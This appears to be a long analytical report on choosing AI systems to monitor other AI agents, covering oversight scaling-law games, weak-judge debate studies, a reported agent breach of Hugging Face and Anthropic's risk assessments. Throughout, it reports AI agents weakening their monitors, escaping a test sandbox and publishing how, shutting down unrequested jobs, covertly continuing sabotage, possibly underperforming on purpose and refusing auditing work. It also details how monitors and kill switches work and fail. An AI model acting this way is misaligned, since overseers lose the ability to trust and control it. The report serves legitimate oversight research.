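# Trustworthiness versus capability in choosing AI systems to guard against other AI

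## Why choosing an AI guard is a dilemma

An AI guard is an AI system used to detect, judge, stop or repair harm done by other AI systems. AI companies already run guards, mostly over their own agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little human direction. The attacker is the system a guard works against, whether people are misusing that system or it is acting on its own.

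Suppose a firm has a few thousand agents at work and could use either of two models to watch them. One is its newest and strongest, finished last month. The other is a year old and clearly weaker, but people have spent that year testing it, using it and studying its mistakes. The new model would probably notice more, but the firm knows much less about how it behaves and would rather not find out while relying on it as a guard. A government choosing a system to watch the agents on its networks faces the same dilemma.

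AI companies have used both new models and older, weaker ones as guards. In March 2026 OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then a new model, to review the sessions of its internal coding agents, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. According to rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reading internal agent traffic. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes Anthropic's monitors as weaker than the models they watch. Price and speed also affect such choices, since a guard that reads everything is expensive to run, so neither company's choice can be attributed to trust alone. Strong guards seem to be common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one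 frontier AI agent, meaning one of the most capable at the time, to monitor another.

Human reviewers can't do the job instead because there is too much to read. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the evaluation group METR investigated. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis.

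A guard's capability and its trustworthiness both matter, and a guard can have one without the other. Capability is how well the system does the task when it tries. Trustworthiness is how far people can rely on it to pursue the task they gave it and not work against them. A guard can be perfectly trustworthy in this sense and still be very bad at the task. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates the two properties in its list of what independent evaluators should check inside an AI company. The list includes both whether the monitors would detect a rogue deployment and whether the monitors are trusted, and each claim needs its own evidence.

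The threat to trustworthiness is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Many guards are meant to catch misalignment, but a guard built from the same kind of model may have the same kind of problem. In the most serious case that rud.is highlights from Anthropic's report, an agent attempted an unsanctioned attack on real open-source software. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" mainly because of this case.

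### The four jobs of a guard

Detection means noticing that something may be wrong, and it depends more on broad coverage than on deep analysis. OpenAI's monitoring system, which the company described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), starts with activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and it also sends for review a random 5% of what they don't flag. A probe needs hardly any general intelligence, but it does need access to the watched model's internals, which a company has for its own models and usually lacks for anybody else's.

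Capability starts to matter when the guard has to judge whether suspicious behaviour was harmful. An agent that opens a restricted file may be intruding or doing what an engineer asked. In OpenAI's system, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigative agent takes over. This agent can check what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the order of events from several transcripts, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. The judge is therefore an agent itself, with very broad permission to read.

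Stopping an AI agent takes authority but almost no intelligence. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Every research job that needs output from a model has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a monitor has asked for the job to end, Control Room refuses all the job's further requests, with a delay of at most 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, every job's requests fail. Control Room doesn't need to understand what the agent was doing. The monitor has to judge that, and Control Room stops the job just as quickly if the monitor is wrong. A designer can have a person review the monitor's decision before the job is stopped. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) allows for both routes, with detection triggering either an automatic safeguard or human review.

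Repairing software is probably the job that demands the most capability and the most trustworthiness. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) notes that the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that AI-driven systems could find and patch software vulnerabilities automatically. A patching system must be able to find the flaw, which is most of what an intruder needs. It also needs permission to change the software it protects if its patches are to take effect without a human approving each one.

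A firm doesn't have to give all four jobs to one model, and OpenAI doesn't. A guard usually isn't the only protection either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines monitoring with work on the models' own alignment, closed test environments and safeguards that block actions. Splitting the work helps most with stopping, which a simple mechanism can do, and least with judging, because a person or system still has to understand what a very capable agent was doing.

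### From small filters to a guardian of the world

The smallest guards are classifiers that do one thing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that Anthropic built in the summer of 2026 and placed inside the environments where the company trains unreleased models by trial and reward. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2026) presents a guardian model that attaches a warning to risky requests instead of blocking them. It uses under 5% of the main model's compute, measured as running time against two fairly small main models.

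The reviewing models and investigators already described rank higher, followed by systems that guard whole sectors. Nouri wants defensive AI built specifically for power grids and DNA synthesis. In a power grid, it would flag abnormal voltage before equipment breaks. In DNA synthesis, it would halt production of an order containing toxin genes. These guards would have the authority to take powerful actions despite their narrow knowledge.

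The idea of using AI to guard against other AI is older than the systems that now do it. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed "AI Guardians", a second layer of AI that would interrogate, audit and monitor working systems such as self-driving cars and, in rare cases, enforce the rules on them. They argued that such systems keep learning after launch and may drift from their instructions faster than any person could follow. Lecture slides from the University of Washington cite these guardians to support the slogan that the best defence against a bad AI will be a good AI.

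The Etzionis thought a guardian need not be cleverer than the system it oversees, only capable enough that the system could not outwit or short-circuit it. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable despite being far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison suits the task of stopping a system better than the task of judging it, because a breaker responds to one measurable quantity and electric current does not adapt to get past it. The Etzionis answered the question of who guards the guardians by saying that humans should keep the last word and an off switch. That is sensible, but it depends on people noticing when to use the switch, and the Etzionis had just argued that people cannot keep up.

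Ben Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012) explores an extreme case, a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers that would delay the Singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) either permanently or until humanity knew how to bring it about safely. Goertzel's earlier essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), gives more of the design. The Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control of a vast number of robots, and a mandate to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its goals. It would also have strong built-in inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Within 200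 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. In effect, one system would do all four jobs and have every permission they could require.

### Three ways a guard fails

An attacker can cause harm by getting past a guard or by disabling it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of the internal system that was monitoring them, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Making the guard more capable does not always solve this, because even a highly capable monitor catches nothing once it has been switched off. Nouri argues that defensive AI in critical infrastructure will be so deeply embedded in the systems it protects that its owners must harden it against tampering like any other national-security asset.

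A guard can also make mistakes when no opponent is trying to outwit it. Hall and Thompson tested several models as auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of those where an agent had hidden its real ability. But if only one transcript in a thousand is bad, that false-alarm rate produces about fifty false alarms for every real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet feasible where it's important to catch nearly every instance.

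Small filters show the same tension. On the test set that Huang and colleagues used, Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter from Meta, correctly classified 96% of harmful requests but only 57% of harmless ones. Their own model correctly classified 86% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones. When they gave it more examples to imitate, it caught more harmful requests but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Its average accuracy barely changed, so the extra examples had made it more likely to flag requests without making it much better at telling the two kinds apart.

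Some errors have little to do with skill. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do Hall and Thompson's auditing task, though the researchers suspect that a different prompt would have fixed this. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that its analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That looks like credulity. If the agent had been trying to mislead its reviewer, the same mistake would count as a defeat for the guard, and it may be hard to tell from the outside whether a guard was deliberately misled or merely credulous.

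Finally, a guard can turn against its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. It might shield the attacker, lie about what it found, or use its own permissions to do harm. METR warned that its analysis was not robust to the possibility that its own AI agents were deceiving it. The warning is not evidence that they did, but an investigator who delegates reading to AI agents because there is too much material cannot then check their work by reading it all.

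Goertzel addressed this worry early. Asked why the Nanny would not make itself dictator, he answered that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. He was more cautious about whether it might misread those goals, which he called a tough problem without a perfect solution. He suggested giving the Nanny a further goal of staying open to the possibility that it was misreading the others, but admitted that it might misread that one as well. Both replies assume that designers can write goals into the machine. He conceded that the job could be harder with a system its makers understood only weakly, such as a close copy of the human brain. Today's language models get their behaviour from training rather than from a list of written goals, so they seem much closer to this harder case than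 to the system he planned for.

Goertzel's case depends on the Nanny AI being much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly to humans however intelligent it becomes. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied, according to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building that friendly AI. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that Goertzel's guardian is still superintelligent and not easy to control. He looks for the simplest and safest system that could do the work, and proposes a narrow "AI Police". Although this guard would be narrower, Turchin still describes it as powering a global surveillance state.

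A guard much weaker than its attacker is likely to be beaten or to miss something important, but many of the abilities that would prevent this would also make the guard more dangerous if it turned against the people it protects. Whoever chooses the guard has to weigh these risks, usually knowing more about what the candidates can do than about what they would do. Rulers have faced a similar choice with armies, because an army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to overthrow it. One response, the defender-must-lead argument, is that AI used for defence has to be at least as capable as the most capable AI it may face.

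## How far a guard can fall behind the AI it watches

How much capability a guard needs depends on how quickly its chances of success fall as the attacker pulls ahead. Defenders can use an older model that they know better if those chances fall slowly, but if even a small lead for the attacker makes the guard useless, they have little choice but to use the strongest model they can get. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this decline in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker supervisors, whether people or AI systems, oversee stronger AI systems. Engels and colleagues treated it as a contest between two players and rated the players much as chess federations do.

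### Rating guards and attackers

An Elo rating is a score of playing strength, taken from chess, in which the difference between two scores gives the chance of winning. Engels and colleagues set language models to play games in which a guard tries to stop an attacker, and they matched every model as guard against every model as attacker. From the results they worked out the ratings that best explained how often each guard won. Each model got two ratings per game, one for guarding and one for attacking. The guard's chance of winning is

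$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{attacker}} - E_{\text{guard}})/400}}$$

where $E$ is a player's rating in that game. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess. If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the guard wins 50% of the time. If the guard is 200 points behind, the power of ten comes to about 3.2 and the guard wins 24% of the time. At 400 points behind it wins 9% of the time.

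A guard that only matches the attacker is therefore a poor one, since it loses half the time. By the same formula, a guard needs a lead of about 800 points to win 99% of the time. How much a single loss matters depends on the job. A monitor that misses an agent cheating on a coding task will probably get another chance to catch it, but may not if the agent was stealing a company's passwords.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. A firm choosing a guard usually knows something vaguer, namely how capable each model is in general. Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a game follows general ability along a line with two bends. Below some level of general ability, $g_1$, a model can't really play, and small improvements make no difference. Between $g_1$ and a higher level, $g_2$, skill rises steadily. Above $g_2$ there is nothing left to gain, just as two superintelligent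 players of tic-tac-toe would draw every time. In symbols, a model with general ability $g$ has the game rating

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $m$ is the number of points of game skill gained for each additional point of general ability. Engels and colleagues tested the idea on Counting-to-21, in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the predicted curve, levelling off once models could find the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models deviated from this curve.

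The upper flat stretch means that an older guard can do a job as well as a newer one if performance on that job has a ceiling and the older model has already reached it. Stopping an agent is probably a job of this kind, but judging one probably isn't.

On the rising stretch, a little algebra shows what the attacker's lead costs the guard. Suppose that the guard has general ability $g$ and the attacker $g + \Delta$, so that $\Delta$ is the capability gap. Each role has its own slope $m$ and its own starting level $b$. The attacker's advantage in the game is then

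$$E_{\text{attacker}} - E_{\text{guard}} = (b_{\text{attacker}} - b_{\text{guard}}) + (m_{\text{attacker}} - m_{\text{guard}})\,g + m_{\text{attacker}}\,\Delta$$

The difference between the two $b$'s is the head start that the game gives one side. Specialised training could add to the guard's head start without making the guard more capable in general. The term containing $g$ shows how the balance shifts when both sides improve together. The capability gap appears only in the last term, and its effect on the guard depends only on the attacker's slope, so how far a guard can fall behind varies from game to game. In a game where equally capable models have equal chances, a general lead of 100 points for the attacker lowers the guard's chance from 50% to 24% if the attacker's slope is 2, and to 43% if the slope is one half. If the slope is zero, the lead has no effect.

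### Four games

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Scores for their 14 models ranged from 1103, for a small Llama model from Meta, to 1377, for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia and tries to eliminate the others one night at a time. During the day, the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect. The five villagers are the guards, and they don't know which player is lying to them. The guards' and the attacker's ratings both rose with general ability in a roughly straight line, but the guards' rose faster. The villagers therefore do better if both sides improve equally. An attacker's lead in ability still hurts their chances, because its rating also rises with ability. The team tested only this arrangement of players,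 in which the guards also outnumber the attacker.

In Debate, two attackers argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the guard is a judge who must pick the right answer. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this from the adversarial set-up. When debaters improve, the one defending the truth improves too, so the result is largely due to the debate format. It also depends on the debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. They drew 20 questions from each of four question sets, and on one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, the judge's capability made little difference either.

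In Wargames, the attacker plays an AI that tries to gain trust and escape from a fictional company close to building human-level AI, and the guard plays the monitor that tries to stop the escape. In each of five simulated months, both sides send a list of actions to a narrator, always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides what happens and, at the end, whether the AI escaped. The guards' ratings rose with general ability, while the attackers' stayed mostly level. However, in a blog post also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the same team says the attackers improved too, only more slowly than the guards, so the attackers' trend may not be flat.

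The team changed the rules of Wargames to help more capable attackers do better, but this made little difference. They suggest that stronger attackers don't win more, perhaps because models of all abilities used similar strategies. It's also possible that the narrator, which was one of the models in the study, couldn't tell an excellent plan from an ordinary one.

Backdoor Code is the game in which extra ability helped the attacker more than the guard. The attacker gets a working Python program and must make it fail on one particular input while still passing its normal tests. The guard reads the code five times, judging each time whether it contains something hidden, and the majority judgment is the verdict. Attackers' ratings rose steeply with ability while guards' ratings hardly rose, so each additional point of capability gap puts the guard at a much greater disadvantage.

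The guards nevertheless had a large advantage. Even the strongest attackers barely won half their games against the weakest guards, largely because working hidden faults are hard to write. An attacker loses automatically if all five of its attempts fail to produce one. Among the faults that worked, Engels and colleagues found that those from more capable attackers were no more likely to get past the guard, so these models were apparently better at programming but not at deception.

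That makes the steep slope hard to interpret. It seems to measure coding skill at a time when models often failed at the coding. Against models that hardly ever fail, the guard would no longer win automatically, and the outcome would depend on whether it could spot the fault. The experiment found no effect of the attacker's ability on whether the guard spotted the fault.

### From games to real guards

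Applying these slopes to a real guard would be risky. The attackers deceived because they were instructed to, and a model pursuing its own hidden aims might deceive quite differently. Engels and colleagues suggest that training models to be adversarial would give a more realistic test, but outsiders can't retrain many of the models they used. The games are also simple. Real software sabotage can spread across many files, whereas these faults were in single programs and often obvious to a human reader. A model that describes a clever escape to the narrator in Wargames may also be unable to carry one out.

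The measure of general ability, Chatbot Arena, is also questionable because it records which answers people like, and people may like an answer for its tone or layout. Engels and colleagues use it as a reasonable stand-in but admit that it's imperfect. Any error in this measure distorts every slope in the study, because each slope compares game skill with it.

The limited range of the data may be the most serious problem for judging how far behind is too far. The strongest model was only 274 points above the weakest, so the study contains no contest in which the guard was 400 points behind in general ability. The team's estimates for gaps of that size, including those for chains of several oversight steps, rely on extending the fitted lines beyond the observed data. All the models also date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may not stay linear for more capable ones.

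A single rating also hides a weakness that matters a lot in security. Suppose a guard catches nine kinds of attack almost every time but never catches a tenth. It will get a good rating against attackers that choose among the ten at random, but it will lose every time to an attacker that has found the tenth. Chess ratings have the same defect, but a chess player who loses to one opening can study it before the next tournament.

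### Weak judges of stronger models

Debate has attracted more research than the other three games. Its appeal is that the judge only has to decide which of two stronger models has the better argument, not solve the problem itself. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this widely in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weak language models as judges and comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the gains Kenton's team found as weak or absent where the judge could see all the evidence. Some of debate's better results came from experiments in which only the debaters could read the relevant text, so they may have helped the judge mainly by quoting from it.

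A weak judge may simply believe what a much stronger adviser tells it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2024 finding by Akbir Khan and colleagues that judges agreed with a consultant more often the stronger it was, and that their accuracy fell as a result. Recchia and colleagues then studied this deference with people as the judges. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and answered again. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

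People got 55% of the questions right alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone got 75% right, so people would have done slightly better by copying its answer every time. Half of them had first read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. These arguments gave no clear benefit overall, but they did help on the questions that the model got wrong, where a judge is most useful. Recchia and colleagues found this benefit in an exploratory analysis, so it is less secure than their main results.

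In a second study, people who looked up the model's claims online became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from a 2022 experiment with more hopeful results, and concluded that its human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. Overseers can rely less on this advantage as models learn more.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong models that disagreed cooperate instead of debate. The models looked for the exact point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A weak model then gave the verdict. They tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two strong models had started with the right answer. The weak judges averaged 49.2% after a debate, no better than the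 50% expected from guessing between the two answers, and 62.1% after a cooperative discussion.

The cooperative method did better, but the judge contributed very little. The strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it endorsed their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Someone who knew which strong model was better and always took its first answer would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the strong models reason honestly, and say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. The cooperative method is a promising way for a layman to consult honest experts, but guarding against an attacker is a different problem.

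Judges seem to do better when the arguments they receive are checked. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model answer programming problems and visual puzzles and argue for its answers. The same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the gain from a single objection by the critic.

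All three successful pairings had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that tested the critic's objections for itself. In one of the two failed pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The size of the gap between judge and stronger model doesn't explain the failures, since in one successful pairing the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, against 62.5% for the stronger model.

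Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because five pairings are very few and answers to programming problems are unusually easy to check. An honest critic can give a weak judge much of its ability. But the critic was as strong as the model under review, and a dishonest one would act as a second attacker, so anyone using this method with a weak guard has to decide whether to trust the critic.

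A weak judge may also do better if it has less to judge. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only picks out simple facts from the record of an agent's actions, and a conventional logic program works out what follows from them. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents they watched got larger, because the larger agents' fabrications were more convincing. Small judges also did worse than large ones. With the logic program, even a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) stayed above 90% accuracy on agents with 72 billion. The ordinary judges' decline conflicts with Backdoor Code, where more capable attackers were no harder to catch. The tasks differ, so both results could be right, but I would not count on skill at deception staying the same as models improve.

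Sometimes a guard misses things for reasons that have little to do with ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a test in which nine models acted as safety monitors and scored, on average, 39 points below the best score the evidence allowed. The test detected no link between a model's capability and its shortfall, though with only nine models it could have detected only a strong one. Several frontier models were among the worst because they gave the same verdict whatever the evidence. A 20-line program reached the best possible score. When seven of the models were told explicitly what to compare, their average rose from 59% to 84%. A lack of ability may still explain part of the remaining shortfall.

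Missing information can matter as much as a gap in capability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for source material the judge couldn't see. A firm choosing between an old guard and a new one might therefore first check what each would be able to read, and whether its instructions specify what to look for. This helps less against an attacker that adapts, because it's hard to write instructions for an attack nobody has thought of.

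### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published before it knew whose agents they were, describes how the company used AI in its response. Over a weekend, the agents stole credentials and spread into several of the company's internal computer clusters. A monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise flagged the break-in.

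Hugging Face then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It used the model to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

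GLM-5.2 was very probably weaker than the models behind the attack, though the evidence is indirect. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. In simulated company networks, where models have to carry out a long attack by themselves, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives the network results less weight because it used only a few networks.

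A guard some months behind the frontier was thus able to work out what a swarm of very capable agents had done. Reconstructing an attack suits a weaker guard because the attack is over and the guard can reread the log as often as it needs to. Hugging Face did not disclose how many events GLM-5.2 misread, so the only evidence that the model did the job well is the company's own claim.

GLM-5.2 was brought in only after the agents had spread through several clusters, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have prevented this. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the problem was reaching someone over a weekend, which a more capable model alone would not have fixed.

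There is also no sign that the agents were trying to hide from GLM-5.2 specifically. They left decoys, but they could hardly have known which model would read the log, since Hugging Face hadn't planned to use GLM-5.2. An attacker that knew which guard it faced might hide better, and anyone can study an open-weight guard.

A model that refuses to do the job is a worse guard than a weaker model that will do it, so guards can't be ranked by capability alone. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run on their own machines. This also keeps stolen passwords and attack data inside the company, and it may be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. But defenders may lose this option. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*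 cites sources who said that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models.

A lag of 4 to 7 months can mean a small difference in ability or a very large one, because the frontier advances unevenly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. When AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outperforms GLM-5.2, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All these tests measure how well a model attacks, not how well it reads logs or notices intruders, and a model that couldn't carry out an attack may still be able to recognise one.

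## How the danger from the guard itself grows with its capability

A stronger guard narrows the gap with the attacker, but it also puts a more capable system in a position of trust. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) offers one way to estimate the added danger. It assesses Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so Anthropic estimates the chance of each separately. Evidence about the model's alignment informs the first estimate, and evidence about monitoring and security informs the second. The danger also depends on how much damage a successful attempt would do, which for a guard depends largely on its permissions.

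### Three factors that multiply

For a single job, the expected harm from the guard itself is

$$R = a \times s \times D$$

where $a$ is the chance that the guard attempts something harmful, $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage if it does. A more capable guard is safer overall only if $a$ falls by a larger factor than $s$ and $D$ together rise.

A better-behaved guard can still be more dangerous. Suppose an old guard attempts something harmful in 4 jobs out of 10,000 and succeeds in one attempt out of ten. A new guard attempts harm in only 1 job out of 10,000 but succeeds half the time, and its owner has given it permissions that let it do four times the damage. Its expected harm per job is five times the old guard's. If the owner had left the permissions as they were, it would be only 25% higher.

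A more capable model is less likely to misunderstand an instruction, which reduces harmful attempts. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on skills such as finding flaws in software, and on covert capability, the ability to pursue a hidden aim without showing it in actions or written reasoning. Damage rises with capability mainly because people give capable models more to do.

The factors also affect each other, since a system that waits for good opportunities will make fewer attempts but succeed at a larger share of them. In one test, Anthropic instructed Mythos Preview to attempt a hidden side task only if it was confident of going unnoticed. The model tried just one task and succeeded at it about 35% of the time. This result may have been a coincidence, because the same instructions lowered the model's success rate in a second test. Still, a low rate of attempts is less reassuring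 if the model is choosing the best opportunities.

Anthropic also considers a model with one consistent hidden aim more dangerous than one that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances. The consistently misaligned model would probably act when the best opportunity came, and could combine many small actions over time, while the other would need its unusual circumstances to coincide with a good opportunity. Anthropic notes that agents that misbehave only in unusual circumstances can still help supervise other agents, provided they don't all fail on the same occasions.

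### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a careless novice but may still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more remote and dangerous places.

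Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely for its own research and engineering, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. Limited permissions alone could therefore no longer rule out any of the six routes to harm it considered, which included undermining safety research and planting flaws in code. Anthropic also thought the model might be able to do everything these routes required if nobody monitored it and it could try again after failing. Much of the remaining reassurance came from evidence that the model couldn't do these things reliably in secret.

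That evidence was mixed. In one test of carrying out a hidden task, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of cases with long written reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. In a similar test, it did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and it was worse at keeping a password secret over a long conversation. Covert capability evidently doesn't have to rise with general capability. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had done badly on purpose, though it thought this unlikely.

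Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also gave less weight than before to the good record of its earlier models, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large.

When Mythos Preview did misbehave, it was usually trying too hard to finish a task. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) lists several incidents from Anthropic's documentation. A tester asked an early version to break out of a restricted test computer. It did, but it also published details of how, which the tester had not asked for. When asked to end one evaluation job, an early version shut down others as well.

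Such behaviour seems to have been less common than in the previous generation. Anthropic's system card describes even early versions of Mythos Preview as less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none in the final version. All the severe incidents involved early versions, before Anthropic made some of its most effective training changes. These included exercises that penalised the model for taking destructive shortcuts and for giving itself extra permissions.

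The early and final versions were presumably similar in capability, so this is some evidence that developers can reduce attempts without weakening the model. It is less reassuring for a firm that wants to adopt a new guard immediately, because Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first used it internally, and it learned of the most worrying behaviour from that use.

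The improvement was not uniform, either. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe AISI tests in which Mythos Preview did not start any sabotage by itself when given an ordinary research task. But when AISI placed it partway through an act of sabotage, with earlier reasoning and actions already pointing that way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and mostly did so covertly. A guard that takes over a job from a compromised agent could be in a similar position.

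Verma and Tkeshelashvili also reject the comparison with a mountain guide. They argue that a climber chooses to take the risk, whereas most people exposed to AI are more like passengers on a plane that has AI for an engine. They're right about consent, since the customers whose data a guard protects will rarely have chosen the guard. But the comparison holds in another respect, because part of the extra danger comes from choosing to attempt something harder, which a guard's owner can decline to do.

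### What Anthropic's later ratings add

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low" in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, attributes the rise to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's late-September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, an upgrade to Opus 5 that matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. It remained "low" for a later model, Mythos 5.2, and the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

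These ratings are weak evidence that risk rises with capability. Anthropic raised the rating in August because of what its models had done, then did not change it as capability continued to improve. The categories may be too broad to reflect smaller changes. They also concern catastrophic harm, so a guard that quietly misjudged a firm's cases would hardly affect them.

The ratings are also judgments by the company that sells the models. thezvi describes such assessments as "a function of vibes", though he thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports that METR questioned the August report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models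 get larger.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

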